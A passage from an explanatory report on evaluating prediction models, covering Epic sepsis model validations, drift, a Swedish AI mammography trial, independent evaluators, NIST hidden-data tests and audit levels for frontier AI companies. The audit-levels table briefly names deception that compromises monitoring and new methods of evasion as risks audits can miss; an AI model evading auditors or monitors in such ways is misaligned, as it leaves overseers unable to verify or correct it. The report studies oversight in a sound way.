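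*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a different weakness, late alerts, in 145,885 visits to two Houston emergency departments that used the threshold Epic recommended. The model alerted staff during 2,253 of the 5,433 visits with sepsis (41%), but sepsis began within six hours after the alert in only 550 of the 5,433 (10%). Half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after it had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

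Researchers suspect several causes for the gap between Epic's figures and the outside results:

- **Antibiotics as a predictor.** Antibiotic orders are a source of leakage, so a model that uses them can score well without giving any warning.
- **A different outcome.** Wong and colleagues note that the developers did not use a clinical definition of sepsis. According to Ostermayer and colleagues, they used lactic acid values. The outside studies mostly used clinical criteria.
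- **Different patients.** Epic trains its models on data from a small number of hospitals. Most of the Houston patients were Hispanic or Black and many were poor, which probably made them unlike the patients in the development data.
- **Overfitting and change over time.** The model may have learned accidental patterns in its training data, or medical practice may have changed after its development.

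Patel and colleagues also mention that hospitals chose different thresholds, which can change sensitivity and PPV but not AUROC. Nobody has measured how much each of the other causes contributed. Only Epic's customers can read its account of its own tests, so outsiders would find it hard to settle the question.

Outside tests sometimes support the developer's results. For Epic's deterioration index, which predicts death or an unplanned transfer to intensive care, the pooled AUROC was 0.79 in outside studies and 0.80 in Epic's own. But individual results ranged from 0.63 to 0.85, so even an accurate average could be a poor guide to performance at a particular hospital.

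### Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records, which Epic calls localising. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

The company reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong and colleagues tested the model on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, using scores it produced in live use. They set the threshold separately at each system so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases. The last row of the table is calculated from their results.

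| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Sensitivity if excluded cases count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

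These AUROCs support the developer's claim. One was within Epic's range, two were above it and one was 0.01 below. Version 2 also did better than version 1 on the same patients, at all four systems and by every measure. This is strong evidence of improvement, because differences between patients can't explain it. Version 1's AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84 in the same data, so at one system it slightly exceeded the range Epic had reported for that version.

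Tests elsewhere gave similar results. Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained version silently at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the Boston area, and found an AUROC of 0.89 for the same definition of sepsis. Tuttle and colleagues tested a version without local training and found an AUROC of 0.86 when they counted by stay.

The developer's figure is still weak evidence by itself. Wong and colleagues cite only a video meeting with two Epic employees in February 2025 for it, so a reader can't check which patients, outcome or unit it refers to. Each of the four systems had also retrained the model locally before using it, so a hospital that installs the standard version can't assume it will match their results.

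An AUROC also leaves out much of what a hospital needs to know, including which threshold to use and how often alerts will be correct. At Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases. At Michigan's threshold of 14, it would have caught more than 60% of Emory's, but with more false alarms. MetroHealth had a higher AUROC than Oregon, but its alerts were less often correct (a lower PPV) because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

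The measured sensitivity also depends on which patients are excluded. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the result of a complete blood count, a common laboratory test, has not arrived. Patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count therefore had no usable score, and Wong and colleagues left them out. This is reasonable for judging the scores the model produces. But to find out how many of its sepsis patients will get a warning, a hospital should count the excluded patients as missed, which lowers sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to 42%. Doctors may recognise many of these patients without help, since they are very ill when they arrive.

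The evidence therefore supports Epic's claim about how well version 2 ranks patients, at least in large health systems that retrain it. It doesn't support using Epic's figures to choose a threshold or estimate how many alerts staff will handle.

### A faulty model or different patients

A model may do worse at a new site because the patients there are different or because the model was never good. The mix of patients alone can lower an AUROC, even if every predicted risk is correct.

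The invented clinic from the start of this report had 900 people with a predicted risk of 1%, 50 with 12% and 50 with 30%. All the risks were correct and the AUROC was 0.82. Suppose a specialist hospital sees only the 100 people at higher risk, of whom 21 have the disease and 79 don't. They form 21 × 79 = 1,659 pairs. The person with the disease has the higher predicted risk in 660 pairs, and the two tie in 789. The AUROC is (660 + 789/2) / 1,659, or 0.64. It is lower than at the clinic, even though the model is the same, because the hospital doesn't see the 900 people who were easy to rule out.

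The Boston data show the same effect. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.89 for all visits but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. In about two-thirds of all visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and most of these patients were easy to recognise as non-cases.

Differences between patients probably explain part of the variation in results among the four health systems that tested version 2. The median visit lasted about five hours at MetroHealth, compared with about 22 hours at Michigan. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that starts before a patient reaches the hospital. Sepsis began in the emergency department in 60% of cases at MetroHealth and 72% at Emory, but 39% at Michigan and 44% at Oregon.

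Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, propose a way to separate the two explanations. They used data on 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals who received a new aortic valve through a thin tube. The models predicted death within 30 days, which happened to 3.3% of the patients. The method has four steps:

1. Leave out one hospital, train a model on 80% of the patients from the other four, and test it on the remaining 20%.
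2. Test the same model on the hospital left out.
3. Give that hospital's patients weights so that, as a group, they resemble the patients in the development data, and calculate the score again.
4. Measure how unusual each patient is, and compare the model's errors for familiar and unusual patients.

The measure in step 4 comes from an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a patient's record into a few numbers and then rebuilds the record from them. After training on the development data, it rebuilds records similar to those data well and unusual ones badly, so a larger error indicates a more unusual patient. A hospital can share the trained autoencoder with outside evaluators instead of its patients' records.

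If the gap between steps 1 and 2 disappears in step 3, the difference in patients probably caused it. If the gap remains, the model may have overfitted, or the same characteristics may carry a different risk at the new hospital. The team repeated the procedure with each hospital left out in turn. Performance was worse at Hospitals 1, 3, 4 and 5 than in the internal test. After weighting, the gap shrank or disappeared for Hospitals 1, 3 and 4 but remained larger for Hospital 5.

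Azizmalayeri and colleagues mainly used the Brier score, which makes these results harder to interpret because it depends partly on how many patients die. The score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, where death counts as 1 and survival as 0, so lower is better. A model that gives every patient the correct average risk p has a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.026 at Hospital 5, where 2.7% died, and 0.037 at Hospital 4, where 3.9% died. Some of the gap at Hospital 4 may therefore reflect its higher death rate. Unusual patients may also have higher Brier scores because more of them die, even if their predicted risks are right. A calibration plot for each group would help to check those risks.

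The death rate can't explain the result for Hospital 5, which had the fewest deaths. Chance may have contributed, because there were only about 45. Doctors there also inserted the tube through the groin in only 56% of patients, compared with 80–95% at the other hospitals. Weighting can correct for recorded differences like this one, but not for unrecorded differences in treatment.

People deciding how to respond to a drop in performance need to know its cause. The model tested on Hospital 4 may still suit the four hospitals that supplied its training data, especially if a program withholds predictions for very unusual patients. If the only problem at a new site is that the predicted risks are too high or too low, recalibrating them may be enough. But Hospital 4 has to treat its unusual patients too, and if the model predicts badly for them, they are at risk whether or not anyone considers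 the model faulty.

### Whether every site should validate

The sepsis results give some support to the title of a 2023 paper by Van Calster and three co-authors, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 within a single hospital network, so a model that does well at one hospital may do poorly at a neighbouring one. Patel and colleagues advise every organisation to at least run a model silently before using it, and to budget for local validation and monitoring.

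Small hospitals may not have enough patients for this. The Boston study included two small rural hospitals, which together had 11,215 visits and 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months. Epic recommends localising version 2 on at least 35,000 visits, which would take one such hospital almost three years to collect. The hospital would see about nine sepsis cases a month, so it would need more than three years to collect the roughly 370 cases required to measure a sensitivity of 60% to within 5 points. By then the model or the hospital's procedures may have changed. A strict rule that every site must complete its own validation could leave these hospitals without a useful model, or encourage them to treat an uninformative test as a pass.

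In a silent run of the same length, a small hospital with about 5,600 visits can still check whether laboratory results reach the model on time and count the alerts its staff would get. If the model flags 560 patients and 28 of them have sepsis, the PPV is 5%, with a margin of error of about 2 points. Only the sensitivity would remain very uncertain, with a margin of error of about 13 points based on 51 cases.

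Small hospitals can pool their data with similar hospitals to measure sensitivity and retrain models. The two rural hospitals used a model trained on about 250,000 visits across their whole group, and its AUROC for their patients was 0.89 (95% interval 0.86 to 0.92). An independent small hospital has no such group, so a vendor or public body would have to organise the shared test. It seems a reasonable compromise to require every site to check its own data and alerts but let groups of similar sites share the larger test. A hospital with unusual patients would still need its own evidence.

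### Drift

A model that passes its local test can become less accurate later, which researchers call drift. The patients may change, for instance when a hospital opens a cancer ward. The records may change, for instance when a laboratory starts reporting in different units. The link between predictors and outcome can also change. If a recession doubles the share of borrowers who default, a credit model may still rank applicants correctly but underestimate every risk. Its AUROC would hardly move, so the lender also has to monitor calibration.

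Some signs of drift appear at once, such as more missing values or a sudden change in the share of people flagged. Checking for them doesn't require outcomes, but it can't show whether the predictions are still right. A lender that predicts default within 12 months has to wait a year to find out, and may meanwhile approve many loans based on wrong risk estimates.

Drift is hard to detect from a small number of cases because results vary by chance. If a hospital has 40 sepsis cases a week and the model catches 60% of them on average, the weekly figure has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. A real drop to 50% could easily go unnoticed for several weeks. Pooling 13 weeks of cases reduces the margin to about 4 points. If the hospital investigates every weekly result outside the 95% limits, it can also expect two or three false alarms a year. The monitoring plan should therefore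 specify how large a change matters, how many cases to measure it over, and who can switch the model off.

Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUROC for each week of their silent run and detected no drift. With more than 240 sepsis cases in an average week, they could have detected a large change. But the run lasted only from mid-March to the end of August, so they could not check for drift in winter, when respiratory infections are more common.

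### When predictions change the outcomes

Once staff act on predictions, the outcomes no longer show what would have happened without the model. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 will develop sepsis if nobody intervenes. The model flags 300 patients, including 60 of the 100. The table compares a silent run with two possible effects of showing the alerts:

| | Silent run | Early treatment prevents half of the flagged cases | Alerts lead to 24 extra sepsis labels |
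|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases | 100 | 70 | 124 |
| Flagged recorded cases | 60 | 30 | 84 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 43% | 68% |
| PPV | 20% | 10% | 28% |

If a model's warnings lead to early treatment that works, the model looks worse because each patient it helped save counts as a false alarm. An evaluator who relied on the resulting performance figures might withdraw a useful model. A developer who retrained the model on the new data could teach it to rate similar patients as low-risk.

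Extra labels have the opposite effect. The Sepsis-3 definition counts a patient as a case only if the patient has signs of failing organs and staff have ordered cultures and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason. The patient then meets the definition, and the alert counts as correct. Self-fulfilling prophecies can inflate a model's results in a similar way.

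Wong and colleagues acknowledge that version 2's live alerts may have led to extra labels, which would have inflated their results. They argue that the effect was probably small, because sepsis was no more common than before and staff were already used to alerts from version 1. These facts suggest that switching versions had little effect on the labels, but they don't rule out an effect from alerts in general, because the earlier period had alerts too. The team would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

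No standard solution exists, but a hospital can reduce the problem. A silent run before release gives it a baseline that the model has not influenced. After release, doctors who don't know the scores can review a random sample of records, including those of unflagged patients, and judge who really had sepsis. This removes much of the bias from extra labels, but estimating how many cases treatment prevented requires a comparison with similar patients whose doctors saw no alert.

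### Accuracy and benefit

A correct prediction helps a patient only if it arrives in time, staff act on it, and the action does more good than harm. *AI as an intervention* therefore recommends evaluating a medical model like a treatment, by its effect on patients. The best test is a randomised trial, which assigns patients at random to care with or without the model.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish breast-cancer screening trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and marked suspicious areas. The trial therefore tested the software, radiologists and rules together.

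The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. These cancers are often more aggressive than those found at screening.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
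| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse than standard screening, and it succeeded because the whole confidence interval is below 1.20. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) still describes the result as a 12% reduction.

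Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI, but that doesn't show that patients benefited. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. Even with the control group's 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 338/431, or 78%. Some of the extra cancers would probably have appeared more than two years later, so finding them early may help. Others might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up and data on deaths would help show how many women benefited.

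The trial does provide good evidence of one practical benefit. An earlier analysis found that radiologists had 44% less reading to do, and the final results show that there was no large increase in interval cancers. The findings may not apply everywhere, because the trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, and its radiologists were fairly experienced. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, recommends continuous monitoring wherever screening programmes introduce AI.

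Laboratory tests can give different results from clinical practice. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence and artificial*, radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. AI support lowered their sensitivity from 81% to 75% and raised their specificity from 67% to 86%. In the original screening, where cancer is rare, radiologists had read the same images with 61% sensitivity and 98% specificity. Radiologists evidently read differently when they see many cancers, so a laboratory test may not predict how they will work with AI in practice.

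Few medical AI products have evidence on patient outcomes. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) reviewed all the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by 5 December 2025. They found registered trials for 34 of the 1,357 devices. The main outcome was accuracy or another indirect measure for 28 of these, and a process measure such as efficiency for three. Only three had a trial whose main outcome was something patients experience directly, such as death, serious illness or quality of life.

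The true number is probably somewhat higher. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials mainly through links in FDA documents, and companies sponsored 32 of the 34. The search could easily miss a publicly funded study like the Swedish one, even though, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the FDA has approved the software that study used. But an earlier review, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, also found few trials, with randomised trials reported for only six of 691 devices.

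A device that hasn't been tested in a trial may still be useful and safe. Some products, such as software that makes a scan faster, may need only evidence that the images are as good as before. A missing trial matters more for a model that changes who gets treatment. The study of version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, for example, was not designed to measure whether the alerts reduced deaths.

A hospital could test this by randomly choosing which wards see the alerts first, while the model runs silently on the others. It would compare deaths among flagged patients in both groups, which avoids the problem of extra sepsis labels. But if 5% of flagged patients die without alerts and 4% with them, the trial would need about 13,500 flagged patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and somewhat more if patients on the same ward have similar outcomes. A small hospital that flags 1,200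 patients a year would need at least 11 years, so hospitals would have to run such a trial together.

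## When someone other than the developer should do the evaluation

A developer could carry out almost every step described so far. It could write the plan, draw a representative sample, lock the test set away and publish its records. The argument for giving the job to someone else has four premises:

1. Developers gain from good scores.
2. An evaluation involves many choices that affect the score and that outsiders can't see.
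3. The people affected by the predictions can't test the model themselves.
4. An outside evaluator would produce a more trustworthy result.

### How well the argument holds up

Developers gain from good scores. In an August 2026 press release, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) presented its top result in a face-recognition test run by the US standards institute NIST as proof of its leadership. A company has the same reason to want a high score when it does the testing itself, and this can matter even if nobody is dishonest. The surplus of AUROCs just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in medical papers suggests that the wish for a good score also affects academics.

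Fear of losing their reputation gives developers a strong reason to fix errors that customers discover quickly, such as a program misreading number plates at a car park, but it works slowly when outcomes arrive late or stay hidden. Epic, for example, took four years to replace the first version of its sepsis model with a much better one. Criticism may have encouraged the improvement, but hospitals could criticise the model only because people outside Epic had measured its performance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also points out that letting companies check their own work has a poor record in other industries.

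Hidden choices can change a score greatly. At Tufts, counting predictions instead of hospital stays lowered the sepsis model's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.62. The Evaluation Cards audit found that most public scores for language models are reported without even basic settings. A developer can address much of this concern by registering a plan and publishing its predictions with the outcomes. Readers would still not know whether the developer had removed difficult cases beforehand, or whether the test cases had also been in the training data. They can be more confident about both if someone else chose and held the cases.

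People affected by a model can seldom test it unless it is in a product that anyone can try. A rejected borrower sees only one decision, but would need hundreds of applications with known outcomes to estimate an error rate. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (Biderman and Scheirer, 2020) describes how racial bias in Twitter's photo-cropping program led a user to start a public experiment on the site, after which Twitter announced that it would give users more control over cropping. The public could not run such an experiment on a benefits office's fraud model. Biderman and Scheirer consider public outcry an unsustainable safeguard in any case, and propose a body like Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies the safety of consumer products.

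The weakest of the four premises is that outsiders do the evaluation better. Developers know how they built the model, and usually have more time, staff and computing power. Brundage and colleagues report that outside assessments of leading general-purpose AI systems rarely last more than a few weeks and sometimes last only days. Software faults may appear only after hours of testing, and an overloaded provider may substitute a weaker version of the model without telling anyone, in which case the outsider would not be testing the product on sale.

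Knowing the system is most useful for finding out why a model fails, and less useful for counting its errors on a fair sample. It therefore makes sense for developers to test as much as they can to improve a model, and for someone else to produce the error count that people need before deciding whether to rely on it.

### Cases where both sides tested

Direct comparisons between developers' results and outsiders' are rare, as the Evaluation Cards audit found for language models. The best ones in this report concern Epic's products. Outside studies found a clearly lower AUROC than Epic had reported for the first version of its sepsis model, but broadly confirmed its figures for the second version and for the deterioration index. Three products from one company are too few to show how often developers exaggerate, but they do show that a reader can't tell from a developer's figure whether outsiders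 will confirm it.

Outsiders have also shown that a high score meant something different from what the developers thought. Researchers had reported that neural networks could recognise criminals from photographs of their faces. According to Biderman and Scheirer, Bowyer and colleagues (2020) found that the photographs of criminals were police mugshots while the others were ordinary public pictures, and that this difference in source completely explained the results.

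Outside evaluators also make mistakes. For example, the leakage in a civil-war model went unnoticed in two published critiques. An evaluator with no stake in the result has less reason to exaggerate, but still needs a plan, good records and an estimate of uncertainty.

### The parts of independence

An evaluator may be independent in some respects but not others. The table shows the usual arrangement for five kinds of evaluator.

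| Evaluator | Who selects it | Who pays | Who holds the test data | Who sets the method | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's internal team | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Hired auditor | Developer | Developer | Auditor or developer | Both, by contract | Both, by contract |
| User, such as a hospital | User | User | User | User | User, unless its contract with the vendor forbids it |
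| Academics | Themselves | University or research funder | Academics or a partner such as a hospital | Academics | Academics and journals |
| Public body | Government | Taxpayers | Public body | Public body | Public body or its minister |

Brundage and colleagues don't count an internal audit team as independent, even if it reports to the board instead of to the product's managers, because it works for the company whose claims it is checking.

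A hospital can test a model on its own patients, which is a great advantage, but it isn't neutral, because managers who have just paid for the model may not want to hear that it doesn't work. Academics can choose their own questions, but they often depend on a company or public authority for access. Journals may also favour surprising failures over results that confirm a model works.

Public bodies answer to politicians, who may use a result for their own purposes. NIST, which is part of the US Commerce Department, compared AI models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. The Commerce Secretary then announced that DeepSeek lagged far behind and thanked President Trump for his AI policy, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*. A public body with an interest in one side winning is not fully independent, though this doesn't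 show that NIST's results were wrong.

Several organisations can also share the roles. In the test of the face-search software used by UK police, the Home Office commissioned the work, London's Metropolitan Police supplied the images, and the National Physical Laboratory did the testing. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives results at two settings. At the stricter one, the software made no false matches in 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database, and it found the right person in 91.9% of searches for people who were in it. Large differences in false matches between ethnic groups appeared only at the looser setting. If the Home Office had been able to choose which setting to publish, it could have reported a test with no false matches. An evaluator therefore needs the right to publish every result, or at least every result in the plan.

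### Testing on hidden data

Sequestered test data are data that an evaluator holds and never shows to the model's developers. NIST launched a programme for this kind of testing, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. In its road map, NIST (2026) describes itself as a neutral third party between organisations that have data and organisations that have models. The process has five steps:

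1. A data provider, such as a laboratory, gives NIST a dataset that is inaccessible to others and a task to perform on it.
2. NIST publishes a specification that describes the task, the source of the labels and the scoring formula. The data themselves stay hidden.
3. A model provider signs a participation agreement and submits a model that works with NIST's software.
4. NIST runs the submitted models in order of arrival.
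5. NIST publishes each model's name and score, with a measure of uncertainty.

The data provider learns how well leading models perform its task without running the test. The model provider gets a comparison with competitors on the same cases. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* says it protects data and models as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for sensitive but unclassified information. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the results of all submitted systems appear online with the names of the organisations that submitted them, so a developer can't hide a bad score after the test. But participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad score can choose not to enter.

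The programme began with three tasks. One is to estimate from an image whether a quantum dot device, which traps single electrons, contains no dot, one dot or two. Another is to judge whether a list of genetic variants correctly describes an image of DNA data. The last is to decide whether three video frames show a public safety emergency. By August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed scores for only one model, an unnamed open-source model from autumn 2025. Lower scores are better. The last column, calculated from NIST's formulas, is the score of a program that ignores the images and always gives the same answer.

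| Task | Hidden test data | Model's score (95% interval) | Best fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 641 images | 0.27 (0.24–0.30) | 0.22 or lower |
| Genetic variants | 10,000 images | 0.56 (0.55–0.57) | 0.50 |
| Public safety | 3,000 sets of three frames | 0.07 (0.03–0.10) | 1.00 |

On two of the three tasks, the model did worse than a fixed answer. For quantum dots, NIST (2026) averages the squared differences between the model's three probabilities and the correct ones. Answering "one third" for each would score at most (4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9)/3, or 0.22. The genetics score is the average of two error rates, so always answering "all correct" would give 0.50, and reversing all the model's answers would give 0.44.

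A model may score worse than a fixed answer because it is bad at these tasks. For the genetics test, NIST (2026) deliberately chose difficult regions of the genome. A misleading prompt or a scoring mistake could also cause the low score, and only NIST can look at the images to find out.

None of the three tasks involves predicting what will happen to a person, and NIST warns against expecting similar performance on other data. AITE has demonstrated a procedure but has not yet tested any developer's claim. NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tasks, datasets and domains. If it does, a group of hospitals could submit patient records as a data provider and have several sepsis models tested on them, as long as the records represent the patients concerned.

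### The record of NIST's face-recognition tests

NIST has tested face recognition on hidden data for much longer. To enter one of these tests, a developer signs an agreement, adapts its software to NIST's interface, runs a validation program, encrypts the package and sends NIST a link. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* describes these steps and says taking part is free.

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, explain the rules that protect the test:

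- **Same output.** NIST first runs the software on a few validation images to confirm that it gives the same output as on the developer's computers.
- **No training data.** NIST supplies no training images, and the software may not adapt to the test images.
- **No network access.** If the software tries to contact a server, NIST stops all tests for that organisation and deletes its reports.
- **Few attempts.** Each developer can normally submit one algorithm every four months, partly to limit how fast it can tune its software to the test data.

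The limit of three submissions a year allows a developer 15 attempts in five years. On a large test, luck would add very little to the best of 15 scores. For example, with an error rate of 0.1% and a million searches, the standard error is 0.003 percentage points. But the developer can still learn from repeated results which types of image its software handles badly, and improve it on those types alone.

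These tests have produced knowledge that no single developer could have provided. By late 2018, NIST had results for more than 200 algorithms from most of the industry. NIST (2020) reports that at least 30 developers had by then outperformed the best algorithm of late 2013. Leakage probably does not explain that progress, because the developers had no access to most of the images, although some may have had copies of the one set that came from the internet.

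In December 2019, NIST compared nearly 200 face recognition algorithms on more than 18 million images of over 8 million people. According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*, most of the algorithms differed in accuracy between demographic groups. A company would have had little reason to publish this finding about its own product, and no way to obtain it for all its competitors' products.

NIST's tests are much less informative about how well face recognition works for the police. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* mentions error rates of about one in 1,000 in these tests, depending on conditions. It also describes how police arrested Christopher Gatlin after software identified him from a grainy photo of a hooded, partly hidden face. In *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores*, Canmetin,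 Zaccour and Rocher (2025) object that NIST's images are too clear and uniform. Only 14% come from webcams at service desks, and even those don't resemble pictures of a crowd or a rainy street.

Canmetin and colleagues contrast reported accuracies of up to 99.95% with a review of live trials in London, where reviewers could confirm only eight of 42 matches. These figures measure different things, and a very accurate program can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. For example, suppose a camera scans 100,000 faces, of which 40 belong to people on a watchlist. If the software recognises 36 of these and wrongly matches only 0.1% of everyone else, it produces about 100 false matches, so only 36 of its 136 matches are correct, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 26%. The other 34 matches in London were unconfirmed, but not necessarily all wrong.

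The criticism of the images is still sound, because even an evaluator who is fully independent of the developers can use a test set that doesn't represent the place where people will use the software. The Policing Project therefore considers NIST's tests insufficient for police use and recommends testing each system as officers use it. Canmetin and colleagues note that independent researchers find such testing hard to do, and propose giving them secure access to data from real use.

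### What secrecy costs

Keeping the test data hidden prevents developers from training on them, but it also prevents outsiders from looking for wrong labels, counting duplicates or seeing who is missing from the data. Outsiders have to trust that the evaluator made these checks.

Publishing the method reduces this cost. In the specification of the public safety test, NIST (2026) assumes that 1% of scenes show an emergency and makes a false alarm 20 times as costly as a missed emergency. The score is:

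Score = miss rate + β × false alarm rate, where β = 20 × 0.99/0.01 = 1,980

Suppose a model catches every emergency and raises a false alarm in one of every 1,000 quiet scenes. It scores 1.98, almost twice as bad as a model that never raises an alarm. Many emergency services would prefer the opposite weights, because a dispatcher can quickly dismiss a false alarm. If a missed emergency counted 20 times as much as a false alarm, β would be 4.95 and the same model would score 0.005.

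The formula also implies that the model in the one published result must have raised no false alarms, unless NIST used weights other than those in the specification. With at most 3,000 quiet scenes, a single false alarm would add at least 1,980/3,000, or 0.66, to the score, and the model scored 0.07. Although this follows from public documents, nobody outside NIST can confirm it or recalculate the result with different weights, because the results page gives only the combined score. Publishing both error rates would make both possible without revealing any images.

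If an evaluator also hides its method, outsiders have nothing to examine. In August 2026, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced AI models. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House disclosed neither the document nor the measures it would use. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government later declined to hand over key documents, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. Some details of a test for dangerous abilities may need to stay secret, but the public has little reason to trust a favourable result if it doesn't know the rules.

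An evaluator can also let another body inspect the hidden data, or release each test set after replacing it. Researchers could then find errors in the old labels and estimate how much those errors affected past scores.

### AI Assurance Levels

Hidden data are enough to test a claim about accuracy, but other claims require access to the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose systems. At higher levels, auditors see more and take less on trust. With black-box access, they can only submit inputs and examine outputs. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's inner workings, and white-box access lets them see all of its inner workings. Each level includes the access given at lower levels.

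| Level | Length | Access | What the audit can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access; samples of training and testing logs; incident reports; interviews with staff | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
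| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; power to examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; checks on hardware; surprise inspections by several separate teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027, if investment started soon. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2, as a near-term goal, for the most advanced companies. They estimate, with what they call great uncertainty, that AAL-1 costs $300,000–600,000, AAL-2 costs $1 million or more, and the two highest levels cost several million dollars a year.

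The levels describe audits of whole companies, but the same reasoning applies to a single prediction model. If a vendor claims that its model detects 60% of sepsis cases, a hospital with data on its own patients and their outcomes needs only black-box access to check. If the vendor claims that it never trained on the test cases, an evaluator needs to see training records. If a buyer wants to know whether the vendor published only its best results, someone has to repeat a sample of the internal tests, which Brundage and colleagues include in AAL-2. An evaluator with new test cases therefore needs much less access than one verifying the developer's own evaluation.

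### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Several proposals for governing AI would license private organisations to certify developers. In most of them, the developer would choose and pay its certifier, and AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that this is a serious design flaw. A certifier that refuses to certify its clients may lose them to a more lenient competitor. After some years, the lenient certifiers would have most of the business, and a certificate would mean little. Brundage and colleagues see the same risk, and say that financial auditing became "rubber stamping" in this way before the 2008 crisis.

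A developer who chooses the auditor can inflate a score even if every auditor is honest. If the developer commissions five audits and publishes only the best one, the published score will be too high for the same reason that the winning model's score is too high when a team tests many models and keeps the best. Registering each audit before it begins would prevent this.

Concern for their reputations can discourage auditors from passing bad models, even when developers pay them. If everyone knew that an auditor was lenient, its certificates would be worthless and developers would stop paying for them. But customers can recognise a lenient auditor only if the failures of certified models become public, so reputation is a poor check on auditors, as it is on developers, where errors stay hidden.

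Another reply is that rules can control the conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues recommend that fees never depend on the result, that auditors disclose their financial ties and sell no consulting to the companies they audit, and that a separate body inspect the auditors. They consider a fixed fee insufficient because an auditor may still think that future work depends on a favourable finding. Other industries also treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees, but this limit is hard to apply to frontier AI because there are so few companies to audit.

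AI Frontiers proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a model's risks has to pay for the resulting harm, so it has a financial reason to want an accurate assessment. Brundage and colleagues agree that insurers have good incentives, but they point out there is little evidence on how well alternative ways of paying auditors work, and don't recommend a particular one.

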